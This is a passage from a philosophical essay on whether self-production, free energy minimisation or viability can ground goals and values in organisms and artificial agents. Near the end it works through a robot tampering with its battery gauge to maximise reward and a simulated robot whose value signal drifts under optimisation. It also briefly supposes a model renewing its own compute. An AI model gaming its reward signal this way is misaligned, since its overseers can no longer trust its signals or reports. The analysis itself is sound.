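Aguilera and colleagues' most serious objection is that the derivation uses the average direction of change, given the present state of the blanket, to predict how the system's most likely state will move. In simulations the two differed, even with very little noise. In a simple example with two variables, the system spiralled in towards a resting point while the average direction of change pointed away from it. They compare this with the statement that organisms on average maximise their fitness, which may be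 true of a population and still tell us little about what one animal will do next.

The 2022 version shows that the whole path of the inside is independent of the whole path of the outside, given the starting states and the whole path of the blanket. This result requires only the pattern of influences. Because a path includes the history that a single moment leaves out, this seems a good answer to the difficulty about blankets, but it is less clear that it answers the one about averages. Aguilera and colleagues studied only weakly coupled linear systems, though they expect stronger or more complicated influences to make matters worse.

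For now, it is safer to say that some persisting systems minimise free energy than that all do. But active inference's models of behaviour don't wholly depend on the general proof, as Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer can build an agent that minimises expected free energy whether or not animals do.

### What every good regulator has

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about models from much weaker assumptions, and it is unusually explicit about where goals come from. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby, who built the homeostat, published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their proof covered only regulators that were not needlessly complicated, and artificial-life researchers have since built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. The 2025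 theorem holds for every good regulator, but it uses a weaker sense of "model".

They begin with an agent, an environment and a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. This definition covers both a thermostat that regulates a room and an animal that regulates its own body.

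A simple example is a thermostat whose good set is any temperature from 19 to 25 °C. The room warms one degree per step when the heater is on and cools one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off when it reads 24 and on when it reads 20. If it starts with the heater on at 20, it is only ever "on" between 20 and 23 degrees and "off" between 21 and 24. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24.

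After each action and each reading, the agent's new belief must include every environment state that the old belief and the new reading leave possible. The agent may forget details, as the thermostat does, but it must not rule out a state that could be the actual one. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that satisfy this condition and as always believing that its goal is met.

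The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than it might seem to. Even a doorstop qualifies, since it has one state and, on this interpretation, one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such models trivial. They put a detective at the other extreme, whose beliefs change in detail with each clue. The theorem doesn't measure where an agent lies between the two, and it covers only systems that move in discrete steps without randomness. The work grew partly out of an attempt to understand Friston's 2019 argument, but whether the theorem has a precise connection with the free energy principle is an open question.

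The important difference for values is that the beliefs must be consistent with how the agent and environment behave, while the goal does not have to be. An observer could widen the thermostat's good set to between 10 and 30 degrees, and the thermostat would still be a good regulator with the same beliefs. Another observer, who wanted a cold store, could choose a good set of 2 to 5 degrees and call the same thermostat a failure. Virgo and colleagues say explicitly that the good set comes from the observer. For a robot, it may be part of the designer's specification, and for an animal, it may represent a hypothesis about evolution.

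The free energy principle likewise doesn't supply preferences, and a system's persistence is not evidence that it has any. For an animal that already exists, a biologist can estimate p from how it and its relatives live, and the principle compactly expresses what evolution has already settled. A new artificial agent has no such record, so someone has to write its p*, as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did for their active inference agent. If nobody does, the agent has to take its preferences from its habits, and it may end up like the lizard in the burrow.

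Virgo and colleagues mention that the good set could be defined without an observer's choice, as all the states in which the system still exists. That definition would rule out the cold store, but only because it makes persistence the standard, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer that standard to any other.

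## Does self-production make things matter to a system?

Whether a thermostat succeeds or fails depends on which temperatures an observer chooses to call good. Some biologists and philosophers think that an organism can succeed or fail without such an observer, because it makes itself and stops existing if it fails to do so. Their starting point is *autopoiesis*, a system's continuous production of its own components and boundary. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word in the early 1970s to define what living things have in common.

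### How a cell makes itself

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes three interdependent processes in a living cell. Metabolism turns nutrients into proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The proteins fold into working shapes, and the fats assemble into a membrane, only because the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The fluid keeps that composition because transport proteins in the membrane, which metabolism made, let nutrients in and waste out. Together, these processes still need a constant supply of matter and energy from outside the cell.

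A car factory also turns raw materials into complicated products, but it doesn't make its own walls and presses. Maturana and Varela called such systems *allopoietic*, meaning they produce something other than themselves. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) puts clocks, robots and computers in the same class because an outside agent makes and arranges their parts. The delivery robot, for example, can recharge its battery but doesn't make it.

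Maturana and Varela did not think that self-production gave the cell a purpose. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) calls living systems purposeless and treats purpose as something an observer adds to the description. On this view, an enzyme in the membrane works and the cell continues, but keeping the cell alive is not the enzyme's purpose. Maturana still held this view later. Enactive theory, which grew out of Varela's work, treats perception and thought as things an organism does by acting on its surroundings. In his analysis of the place of value in enactive theory, Barrett calls Maturana and Varela's original framework "purely proscriptive". It rules out changes that would end self-production but doesn't rank the ones that remain. Ashby's requirement to stay within limits has the same gap.

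### From metabolism to concern

The philosopher Hans Jonas had already tried to fill this gap in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Jonas argued that an organism has to keep maintaining its own existence, because it continually replaces its matter and dies if the exchange stops, whereas a stone stays the same stone by keeping the same matter. A machine that steers by feedback also differs from an organism, since it still exists when it is idle. He concluded that an organism is concerned with its own existence. He thought that people can recognise this concern in other living things because they know it from their own bodies. This is a natural way to understand a dog, but it is much harder to justify for a bacterium.

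Andreas Weber and Varela combined Jonas's philosophy with autopoiesis in *Life after Kant* (2002), a striking change of position for Varela. Immanuel Kant had argued that people can't help seeing an organism as purposive, because its parts produce and maintain one another, but that they can't know whether it is. Weber and Varela replied that the purpose is real because autopoiesis explains how such an organisation works. In their view, a self-producing system's basic purpose is to maintain its own identity, and other things matter to it because they help or hinder this. Sugar, for example, is significant as food only in relation to an organism that can live on it, such as a bacterium.

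A candle flame is a problem for this argument. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so the flame also sustains itself and goes out if it stops doing so. Yet it would be odd to say that wax matters to a flame. Jaeger would answer that a cell builds the structures that channel its energy, such as enzymes and membranes, while somebody else made the candle's wick. This is a real difference in organisation, and it excludes the flame. But it isn't obvious why building its own channels should make a system concerned about what it needs. Barrett likewise finds it hard to tell whether Weber and Varela have gone beyond the original framework.

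### Better, worse and adaptivity

Even if self-production does give an organism a purpose, it provides only two grades, success and failure. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, objected that this is too little to explain why anything should be better or worse for an organism that is still alive. Take a bacterium that dies when its energy store reaches zero:

| Energy store | Change per minute | Still producing itself? | Time until death at this rate |
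|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −1 | Yes | 90 minutes |
| 10 | −1 | Yes | 10 minutes |
| 10 | +1 | Yes | Not approaching death |

The three rows are equally good by the standard of self-production alone. The bacterium may also be robust enough to survive poor conditions without detecting a problem. Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*, a system's capacity to detect that it is nearing the limits of its viability and to act on that. An adaptive bacterium would try to reverse the trend in the second row but would not need to in the third. The homeostatic reward makes a similar distinction, but a programmer supplies its set point.

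The usual example is a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient. *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier and delays the next tumble if the concentration is rising, so it doesn't need to locate the sugar. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres per second, for two seconds when heading up the gradient and one second when heading down. After one run in each direction, it is 20 micrometres closer to the sugar.

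Maturana would say that sugar enters a bacterium and self-production continues, without assigning the sugar any value. Weber and Varela would add that the sugar is food because this particular organism lives on it. Di Paolo would add that moving up the sugar gradient is better for the bacterium than moving down it, and that the bacterium acts on this difference before a shortage can kill it. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) acknowledge that adaptivity and related ideas extend the original theory of autopoiesis and may depart from it.

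In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use, so the receptors involved respond to a sign of food and not to any benefit from eating it. Another of its receptors does respond to the state of its energy metabolism, which is closer to what Di Paolo requires. Heylighen uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term *vicarious selectors* for inherited signs of this sort, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it does harm. Much of what looks like an organism's own sense of better and worse is therefore inherited, like the evaluation networks of Ackley and Littman's agents.

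### Precariousness

Later enactive theorists add that a system must be *precarious*, meaning that its parts and processes would run down without the activity of the whole. On this view, nothing could matter to a system that would keep existing whatever it did. A wine glass is fragile but not precarious, because it can last for centuries in a cupboard. A cell's proteins break down within hours or days and its membrane leaks, so it survives only by constantly replacing and repairing them.

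The delivery robot isn't precarious in this sense. If its battery runs flat and somebody recharges it a month later, it will probably work as before. But Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines has exceptions. Clinics keep frozen embryos for years, and tardigrades can dry out, stop nearly all metabolism and revive when they get wet. So an organism can sometimes stop without ceasing to exist, as long as cold or special chemistry keeps it from decaying.

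### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a test in *Defining Agency* (2009). They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its relation to its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. The definition has three conditions. *Individuality* requires the system to set itself apart from its surroundings through its own activity. *Normativity* requires it to regulate its activity by norms, which on this account come from what it needs to continue. *Interactional asymmetry* requires it to be the source of the activity. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate the last condition in *Transforming Agency* (2024) with a hospital patient. The nurse's care serves the patient's needs, but the nurse is the one acting.

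| System | Individuality | Normativity | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium on a sugar gradient | Makes its own parts and membrane | Sugar sustains it and poison damages it | Changes its own swimming |
| Thermostat | None | The householder sets the temperature | Slight |
| Self-charging robot | Restores its charge but not its parts | The designer sets the threshold, though a flat battery does stop the robot | Considerable |
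| Language model | None | The developers set the training objective | Partial, and greater with tools and memory |

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) asks whether a system can assess its own behaviour and, separately, whether the standard of assessment comes from the system. A thermostat shows why graded assessment isn't enough for anything to matter to a system. A thermostat that measures how far the room is from a target temperature can continuously track whether the gap is shrinking, but it is measuring the room, and a cold room does it no harm.

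The self-charging robot is a harder case because it measures something it depends on. If it learns by reinforcement, it can also judge an action by its long-term consequences. Rafiee and Sutton consider this a real advance over simple control, but point out that the reward function still comes from outside the robot. The robot meets the asymmetry condition fairly well, since nobody has to push it to the charger. It falls short mainly on individuality, because its activity maintains almost nothing except its charge.

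It is difficult even to identify what in a language model might produce itself. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that processes it and the underlying hardware, which works in the same way whether it is running a language model or something else. None of these produces or sustains the others as the parts of a cell do. Answering badly also doesn't put the model at risk of degrading, and its training objective is external to it. They think language models come closer to meeting the condition of asymmetry. A bare model responds to a prompt, but each word it produces becomes part of its next input, and adding memory, planning and tools lets it direct more of what happens next.

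They also argue that a language model lacks norms because it doesn't notice its mistakes unless someone prompts it to check. This is weak evidence now, because models trained to reason in text before answering often notice an error halfway through and change course unprompted. The conclusion about normativity can still hold without this evidence, since a system may be very good at catching its mistakes by a standard that somebody else gave it.

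These conditions don't strictly require metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues treat simple protocells as a model case of agency but state that agency is not restricted to living organisms. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that a network of habits could meet the conditions at another level. A habit is self-sustaining because it makes its own repetition more likely, and precarious because it fades without practice. A person may defend a way of life built from habits that do nothing for the body. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from protocells to human autonomy. Perhaps an artificial agent could develop some of these forms of agency without ever having had a metabolism.

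### The dispute over machines

Jaeger thinks that no algorithm on a digital computer will get that far. A program may select its own tasks and model its surroundings, but it always does so on behalf of a person or organisation that supplied its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on. Learning from enormous datasets makes the goal less explicit but doesn't make it the program's own. He doesn't expect larger models to help either. It may be impossible to predict a large model's output without running it, but its basic operations stay fixed while it runs, whereas a cell continually rebuilds the structures that determine what it can do next.

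Heylighen's claim that language models take their goals from users rests on a similar contrast. The models are allopoietic because they produce answers for other people, and he calls them *allotelic* because their goals are also other people's. Humans are *autotelic* because they can choose goals by their own values. A data centre needs electricity and cooling, but its staff and equipment provide both, and neither affects what the model computes. If the power failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore it. Developers and users have also selected these systems for usefulness rather than survival. He concludes that language models have *acquired preferences* from text and human feedback, but no *inherent values*.

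This seems a fair description of a model that answers questions in a chat window. It is less secure for a model that acts through tools, since a model that controls a cloud account could well renew its own computing time as part of a longer task. A model's goals also come from its training as well as from the user's prompt. When it refuses a dangerous request, it is following a preference from training against the user's wishes. Heylighen could answer that the developers' goals are external too. But where a goal comes from doesn't determine how persistently a system will pursue it, so his distinction is more useful for deciding whose goal it is than for predicting behaviour.

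Researchers who are more hopeful about machines mostly claim that engineers can build parts of the structure. Rafiee and Sutton want artificial agents to learn from continual interaction, perceive by acting, have bodies that shape what they perceive, and have standards that come from their own organisation. They find partial versions of the first three in existing systems and say that the last remains unrealised. They leave open what an artificial agent would have to maintain, but suggest its battery, hardware or learned skills. An agent that had to maintain its skills would be close to the network of habits.

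Candia-Rivera has a more detailed design for *interoceptive* AI, meaning agents that sense and regulate their own internal state. He sets four requirements that an experimenter could measure. The agent must keep accurate estimates of its own condition, hold its internal variables within bounds when something disturbs them, adjust its learning or exploration to its uncertainty, and change its subgoals when its condition changes. An internal variable qualifies by what it does in the system. A battery reading on a display doesn't count, whereas an estimate of uncertainty that changes the agent's decisions might. One version of the reward is

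rₜ = r_task − λc(vₜ)

where r_task is the reward for the job, vₜ stands for the internal variables, c is the cost of leaving their preferred ranges, and λ sets how much that cost matters.

Candia-Rivera suggests that success at its task may not make up for serious internal instability in such an agent. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this. If λ is 2 and overheating has a penalty of 3, the agent loses 6, so it will still overheat for a parcel worth 10. His full design therefore adds a layer that gives stability priority, and it is mainly this layer that stops the agent from exceeding its limits for a large enough reward.

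The delivery robot could probably meet all four requirements with some extra programming, and it would be a better robot, but it still wouldn't make or sustain its own body. Candia-Rivera uses "meaning" in an engineering sense and accepts that artificial systems have no existential concern. He and Jaeger therefore disagree less than their language suggests, since he is describing how an agent might regulate itself and Jaeger is asking whether that regulation matters to the agent.

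### Would a simulated metabolism count?

If existing machines lack self-production, a programmer could try to simulate it. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published the first attempt in 1974. Particles moved about on a grid, and a catalyst turned pairs of them into links, which joined into a chain around the catalyst. Links occasionally fell apart, and new ones made inside the chain filled the gaps. The simulated cell thus kept producing its own boundary, which held in the ingredients for making new links.

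The case for counting such a system is that autopoiesis is a form of organisation, which doesn't depend on material. Maturana and Varela defined life as autopoiesis in physical space, which leaves room for another kind inside a computer. Jaeger himself accepts that programs can reproduce self-producing dynamics, and that some can rewrite their own rules as they run. Critics often repeat John Searle's remark that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. A defender can reply that a storm would have to act on something outside the simulation to make anyone wet, whereas a system maintains itself by acting on itself. On this view, a simulated cell can depend on simulated sugar without digesting real sugar.

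Jaeger thinks that it still wouldn't be alive. One reason is a mathematical argument, which goes back to the biologist Robert Rosen, that no algorithm can capture everything a self-producing system could do. Another is that computers keep software separate from hardware. In a cell, the genes specify the enzymes that copy and read them, but these enzymes work only after folding in a fluid that the whole cell maintains. Physics causes the folding, and the genes don't encode it. In a simulation, a programmer has to supply the rule for every such event. For example, when Barry McMullin and Varela rebuilt the 1974 model in 1997, they found that the original program had relied on a rule missing from the published description. The rule kept new links from joining together before they were needed to repair the boundary.

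Bishop and Nasuto also answer no, although they are mainly interested in consciousness. They distinguish *weak embodiment*, in which engineers make a system's parts and connect them to a controller, from *strong embodiment*, in which the system's own metabolism produces and sustains both its body and its control processes. They cite a mobile robot that Nasuto and colleagues connected to a culture of living rat brain cells. The cells received signals from the robot's sensors and controlled its movements, but the researchers saw no evidence of independent agency. This shows at most that living tissue isn't sufficient, and it isn't clear what such a small culture could have done to show agency.

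The two answers differ on precariousness. The simulated cell decays because the program includes a rule for decay, and deleting that rule would make the cell immortal. Nobody can make a bacterium immortal that way. It matters less that a programmer can pause the simulation, since freezing pauses an embryo too. So a simulated metabolism probably does have the organisation that Maturana and Varela described, but its danger exists only because a programmer put it there, and anyone who follows Jonas will want the danger to be real. An artificial cell built from real chemicals would avoid most of these objections. Jaeger expects that artificial general intelligence, if it ever arrives, will come out of a biological laboratory, and Bishop and Nasuto leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness. Man and Damasio's soft robot would fall in between, because its skin could really tear but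 the robot would not have grown it.

### Is a designed survival variable still the designer's goal?

An engineer chooses a robot's set points, so critics can object that keeping the battery near 70 per cent is the engineer's goal rather than the robot's, just as a thermostat's target temperature is the householder's goal.

Animals didn't choose their needs either. Natural selection gave a rat its hunger, and nobody concludes that the hunger belongs to natural selection. Critics can reply that natural selection is not an agent, so the hunger has no owner but the rat, whereas a robot's target has another obvious owner, its designer. But a target can belong to both. If a laboratory designed a bacterium from scratch to clean up oil, the bacterium would still starve without food, and its need for food would seem to be as much its own as any other bacterium's.

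A better test may be to ask what would happen if the designer's target disappeared. If the engineer deletes the 70 per cent figure, the robot no longer has a target to recharge to, but it still stops when its battery runs flat. Its need for charge, like a soft robot's need for an untorn skin, doesn't depend on the specification. But the need is rather weak, because stopping leaves the robot's body intact and its other parts never depended on what it did. If the designed bacterium lost its tendency to seek food, it would starve and then disintegrate. On this test, a need can be the system's own even if a designer was involved, and engineers could make a robot's needs more its own by making more of its body depend on what it does. However, this would also make the robot easier to destroy, and few customers have reason to want that.

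## Can staying viable ground value judgments?

A robot whose body depended on what it did would need charge and repairs in much the way an animal needs food. But a value judgment involves more than a need, because the one who makes it can be mistaken and can give reasons for it. An argument that leads from needs to value judgments has four steps:

1. Charging keeps the robot going.
2. So charging is good for the robot.
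3. So the robot has a reason to charge.
4. So the robot can judge that charging is good.

An engineer can check the opening claim with a voltmeter, but each "so" after it introduces a further claim that a voltmeter can't test. People say oil is good for a car engine because it keeps the engine running, but nobody thinks the engine has a reason to want oil. A newborn baby probably has a reason to be fed, if anyone does, but can't yet judge that milk is good.

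### Rand's indestructible robot

The novelist Ayn Rand argued in her essay "The Objectivist Ethics" (1964) that only something that can die can have values. She defines a value as something one acts to gain or keep. She thinks such action requires an alternative, and that only living things face the basic one, between existing and not existing. Her example is a robot that moves and acts but cannot be damaged, destroyed or changed. In her view, it could have no interests, goals or values because it would have nothing to gain or lose. She concludes that an organism's own life is the standard for all its values, so that whatever furthers its life is good and whatever threatens it is evil.

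The example is persuasive partly because a robot that nothing could change would be not only safe from harm but also unable to see, remember or learn, which may be why it seems to value nothing. Suppose instead that an indestructible robot can learn and has spent a century protecting a forest from fire. It acts to keep the forest and it can fail, so the forest fits Rand's own definition of a value, even though a fire wouldn't harm the robot.

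The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar objection in his 1971 article "On the Randian Argument". According to *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a Conjectures and Refutations blog post hostile to his arguments, he asked whether someone could program a machine to value things that don't affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) also credits him with the charge that Rand assumes what she has to prove, that a non-living thing can't come to harm. Real robots can break, sometimes because they fail to act, so by her reasoning they could have values too.

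The point about real robots supports Man and Damasio, who want to give machines something to lose. The forest robot is a problem for them because it suggests that an agent can have values with nothing of its own at stake. Rand could reply that the forest matters to the robot's programmer and not to the robot. But after the robot has gone a century without its programmer, there seems to be no reason to call the goal someone else's unless we assume that only mortal things have goals.

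### Inherited standards

The argument looks strongest for organisms, because evolution has fitted their preferences to their needs. Donald Campbell's vicarious selectors are inner preferences that stand in for natural selection, and Heylighen describes how they build up into a hierarchy. One of the oldest is the cell membrane, which lets in food and keeps out toxins. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush in the first place. In people, concepts, beliefs and social norms also act as selectors. These mechanisms work side by side, and no single score sums them up.

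This account has the advantages of offering a gradual route from chemistry to morality and explaining how a preference can be mistaken. An animal may like a sweet fruit that is poisonous. Its preference is then wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on the animal's tastes or on an observer's choice, whereas the standard for a thermostat does depend on an observer's choice.

But natural selection doesn't favour survival as such. A female octopus stops eating while she guards her eggs, and usually dies around the time they hatch. The instinct that keeps her there is a mistake if judged by her own survival, but a success if judged by the number of her offspring. Heylighen equates fitness with "survival, growth, and reproduction", which hides the conflict between them. Biologists can explain why the instinct evolved, but that doesn't settle whether following it is good for the octopus.

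The British philosopher Philippa Foot proposed a standard that handles the octopus better. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she judged a living thing by what its kind needs in order to live in its characteristic way. An oak needs deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective whether or not anybody wants the tree. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective too. Foot borrowed Peter Geach's comparison of human virtues with the stings of bees. Bees need stings, even though a bee may die by using its own. People likewise need to rely on each other's promises, so someone who breaks promises lightly has a defect, even if a particular broken promise does no damage. The idea goes back to Aristotle, whom Salmieri, in *“Man’s Life” as the Standard of Value*, credits with being the first to think of life as an activity that takes distinct forms.

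Foot's view supports inferring what is good for an organism from what it needs, but it uses a richer standard than viability. She denied that a good human life consists only of surviving and reproducing. Her view is also hard to apply to artificial agents, because the first robot of a new type has no characteristic way of life except the one its designers planned. A judgment that the robot is defective would therefore depend on their plan.

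### From benefit to reason

Even if an organism's life determines what is good for it, it isn't clear that the organism has a reason to pursue that good. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining how. "You ought to drink" follows from "water will keep you alive" only with a further premise, such as "you ought to stay alive".

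Rand thought she had closed the gap between "is" and "ought" by arguing that the fact that a living thing exists determines what it ought to do. Her defenders usually put this as a conditional: anyone who chooses to live must value what life requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a dilemma about that choice. If people ought to choose life, the argument has started from an "ought". If the choice isn't a moral one, suicide can never be wrong, and it seems that a suicide bomber does no wrong by killing other people, since morality is only for those who want to live. In *Is Life the Ultimate Value*, Ole Martin Moen uses the name "the problem of subjectivity" for the conflict between a choice that comes before reason and a standard that is supposed to bind everyone. He examines four attempts to solve it and finds none satisfactory.

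The philosopher Eric Mack objected that someone who chooses to live could value survival as a means to a certain kind of life, such as one devoted to God or to the environment. Rand's defenders answer that any ultimate end other than survival would lead to death if one pursued it consistently. That seems false of many ends, since someone who wants above all to measure a glacier for fifty years has to stay alive that long.

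The delivery robot likewise has a reason to charge even if it aims only to deliver parcels, at least in the thin sense that charging serves its aim. A benefit therefore gives an agent a reason to act once the agent has an aim that the benefit serves, and that aim doesn't have to be survival. A designer who rewards survival has supplied an aim rather than derived one from the robot's needs.

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a related objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903), which criticized, among other things, Herbert Spencer's attempt to base ethics on evolution. Someone who knows all the facts about a system can still sensibly ask, "This keeps the system going, but is it good?" It would be silly to ask, "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?", because "unmarried" is part of what "bachelor" means. Moore concluded that "good" can't mean "keeps the system going", or anything else of that sort.

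A common reply to Moore's open question argument is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before chemists showed that it was. So the argument doesn't rule out discovering that goodness consists in viability, but a defender of that view needs evidence, as the chemists did. At a minimum, what keeps a system going should match what people judge to be good after careful thought.

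### Four hard cases

A parent who dies pushing her child out of the path of a lorry has done badly by the standard of her own survival. A biologist might instead use *inclusive fitness*, which also counts the effect of an act on relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so the sacrifice raises the parent's inclusive fitness if she would have had no more children, but probably not if she would have had five more. It does not raise an adoptive parent's. Yet few people would admire the adoptive parent less, or judge the biological mother by how many more children she could have had.

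In a similar case from Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, a young man with fatal injuries stays alive just long enough to warn a friend of a plot to seize the friend's factory. Troynovant's *Life and Value in Ayn Rand's Ethics* calls the scene one of her most moving and argues that, by her own logic, his actions have no value. Douglas Rasmussen, in a comment for Cato Unbound (2010), rejects the reading of Rand behind this objection because he thinks that by "life" she meant life as the kind of thing one is, not bare survival. His reading makes her view more plausible but also brings it close to Foot's, so the dying man's act is good because of what a human life should be like.

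Judging a proof presents a different problem, because whether the proof is valid has nothing to do with anyone's survival. Suppose a mathematician's job depends on her proof, and she finds that line 40 doesn't follow from line 39. The discovery is bad for her, but her judgment that the proof fails is correct. Perhaps humans can reason because people who reason well tend to live longer, but that would explain only how she came to have the ability. Line 40 wouldn't follow even if believing the proof helped everybody live longer.

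Viability also gives little help in dividing things fairly. Suppose two strangers in a desert find ten litres of water, and each needs three to reach the nearest town. Both will survive whether one takes seven litres and leaves three or they take five each. Most people would call the equal division fairer, unless the strangers differ in some relevant way, but it doesn't change who survives. If there are only five litres, one of them will die, whether the stronger seizes the water or they draw lots. Fairness often helps societies last, so it might be defended on grounds of viability, but very unequal societies have lasted for centuries, and these two strangers may never meet again.

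The parasite raises a different problem. A tapeworm thrives in a child's gut, and the child's dinner is, in an ordinary sense, good for the worm. This gives the child's doctor no reason to leave the worm there. A benefit to a system matters from that system's point of view, if it has one, but people who judge something to be good usually mean that others should accept the judgment too. We can therefore infer what benefits the parasite from what keeps it viable, but that benefit is too weak a basis for a value judgment that anyone else has to share.

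### Growth as a standard

A defender who finds survival too low a standard might prefer growth, but a measure of growth can reward behaviour that destroys the system. Suppose a colony of animals can either live cautiously and grow by 5 per cent a year, or take risks and have an even chance each year of tripling in size or dying out.

| After ten years | Cautious colony | Risky colony |
|---|---|---|
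| Average size, compared with the start | 1.6 times | 58 times |
| Chance that it still exists | 100% | about 0.1% |

The risky colony's average comes almost entirely from the one case in 1,024 in which it survives and grows to 59,049 times its original size. Anyone who judged the two ways of life by average growth would choose the one that nearly always ends in extinction.

Growth can also be harmful when chance plays no part. A tumour grows until it kills the body that feeds it. Heylighen gives the example of rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish, which leads to many thin papers instead of a few good ones. He cites *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target.

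Survival has the opposite weakness, since a bacterial spore can last for many years by doing almost nothing. Doctors use neither standard alone. They worry when a child stops growing or an adult's heart starts growing, because they have an idea of how much growth is healthy for a body of that age. That idea is already a value judgment, or at least a standard like Foot's, so growth can't ground it.

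### Set points and sensors

Even if viability were the right standard, an agent couldn't observe it directly. It has to rely on signals such as hunger or a battery gauge reading, and on set points that come from a designer or from past selection. Set points from either source can be out of date. The human taste for sugar and fat, for example, was presumably more useful when both were scarce.

An agent can also satisfy the signal without meeting the need. Suppose the delivery robot has a charge of 20 per cent and a set point of 70, and uses one point of charge per step. The charger is five steps away and fills the battery in one more. The robot's homeostatic reward is the fall in its drive, which is calculated from its gauge reading. If it drives to the charger, it loses one point of reward at each of five steps and then gains 55, for a discounted total of about 28 when γ is 0.9. But suppose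 it can also reach the wire to its gauge and fix the reading at 70, which would gain it 50 immediately. A robot that maximised this reward would tamper with the gauge, and would stop about ten steps later, when its charge reached 10 per cent, with the gauge still showing 70.

A penalty for running flat would prevent this only if the penalty was large enough and the robot could foresee that tampering would make it run flat. Protecting the wire would be simpler, but a clever robot might find another way to change the reading.

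Rand calls pleasure and pain automatic guardians of an organism's life, but they can mislead it, just as a bacterium can be misled into swimming towards a chemical it can't use. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, deny that the signal creates the value. If it did, a mutation that made an organism respond to poison as if it were food would make poison good for it until it died. They find this strange, and think that what is good for an organism depends on how the whole organism works. For example, a drug's value to a patient's body can reverse because his body has changed. After taking increasing doses, he may need an amount that would kill most people, and may die without it.

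This seems the right account of where the standard lies, but what is good for the agent depends on its whole body, and the agent has access only to signals. To discover that a signal was wrong, the robot would have to notice, for example, that the gauge had read 70 all day although it hadn't been near a charger, and then trust that reasoning more than the gauge. An agent that could do this would come much closer to making judgments. Its survival might well depend on this ability, but a reward for a good gauge reading wouldn't encourage the robot to use it.

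### A value signal that lost its meaning

Rohde and Di Paolo (*“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, 2006) tested a popular design in which one part of an agent produces behaviour and a separate part, the value system, guides learning by rating how well things are going. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman had proposed that brains contain such systems. In his theory, a value system for reaching becomes active when the hand gets close to its target, and this strengthens the connections that brought the hand there.

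Rohde and Di Paolo simulated a robot with two wheels and two light sensors. Each sensor registered only whether there was light on its side, not how bright or far away it was. An evolutionary algorithm, which kept the better controllers and mutated them, shaped a small neural network to approach a series of lights and to produce a signal that rose as the robot got closer. At this stage the signal had no effect on the robot's behaviour.

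The network that they analysed in detail was very simple, but its signal followed the robot's distance from the light remarkably well:

| Left sensor | Right sensor | Value signal | What the robot was usually doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Dark | about 0 | Searching for the light |
| Dark | Lit | about 0 | Turning towards the light |
| Lit | Lit | about 0.5 | Approaching the light |
| Lit | Dark | about 0.8 | Circling close to the light |

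The rule that light on the left is good and light on the right is bad makes no sense by itself, but it worked because of how the robot moved. The robot turned right until its left sensor detected the light, approached with its right sensor detecting the light intermittently, and finally circled with the light always on its left. The signal therefore measured success only for a robot that moved this way.

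Rohde and Di Paolo then kept the value system fixed and let the three connections from the sensors to the motors evolve, selecting for the highest signal. The robot soon got worse at finding lights. After 50 generations it was avoiding the light in a wide circle, which kept the light on its left and the signal high. The signal had changed the robot's behaviour, which in turn changed what the signal meant, an effect they call *semantic drift*.

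This is a small-scale version of the tampering problem, except that the robot satisfied its value system just by moving differently, without touching its sensors. The experiment also shows why a close match between a signal and success is poor evidence that the signal can serve as a goal, since the match was excellent until the robot began to optimise the signal.

Rohde and Di Paolo draw a stronger conclusion, that a value system must either be part of the agent's changing body, in which case its meaning will drift, or stay rigidly separate, in which case it can't produce new values. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because their value signal evolved to rate behaviour without affecting it, so nothing had selected it for guiding learning well. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, the evaluation networks did guide learning, and agents whose networks guided it badly left fewer descendants.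 Rohde and Di Paolo present their model as an illustration of a possibility, and accept that a value system can work in a robot with a limited range of behaviour.

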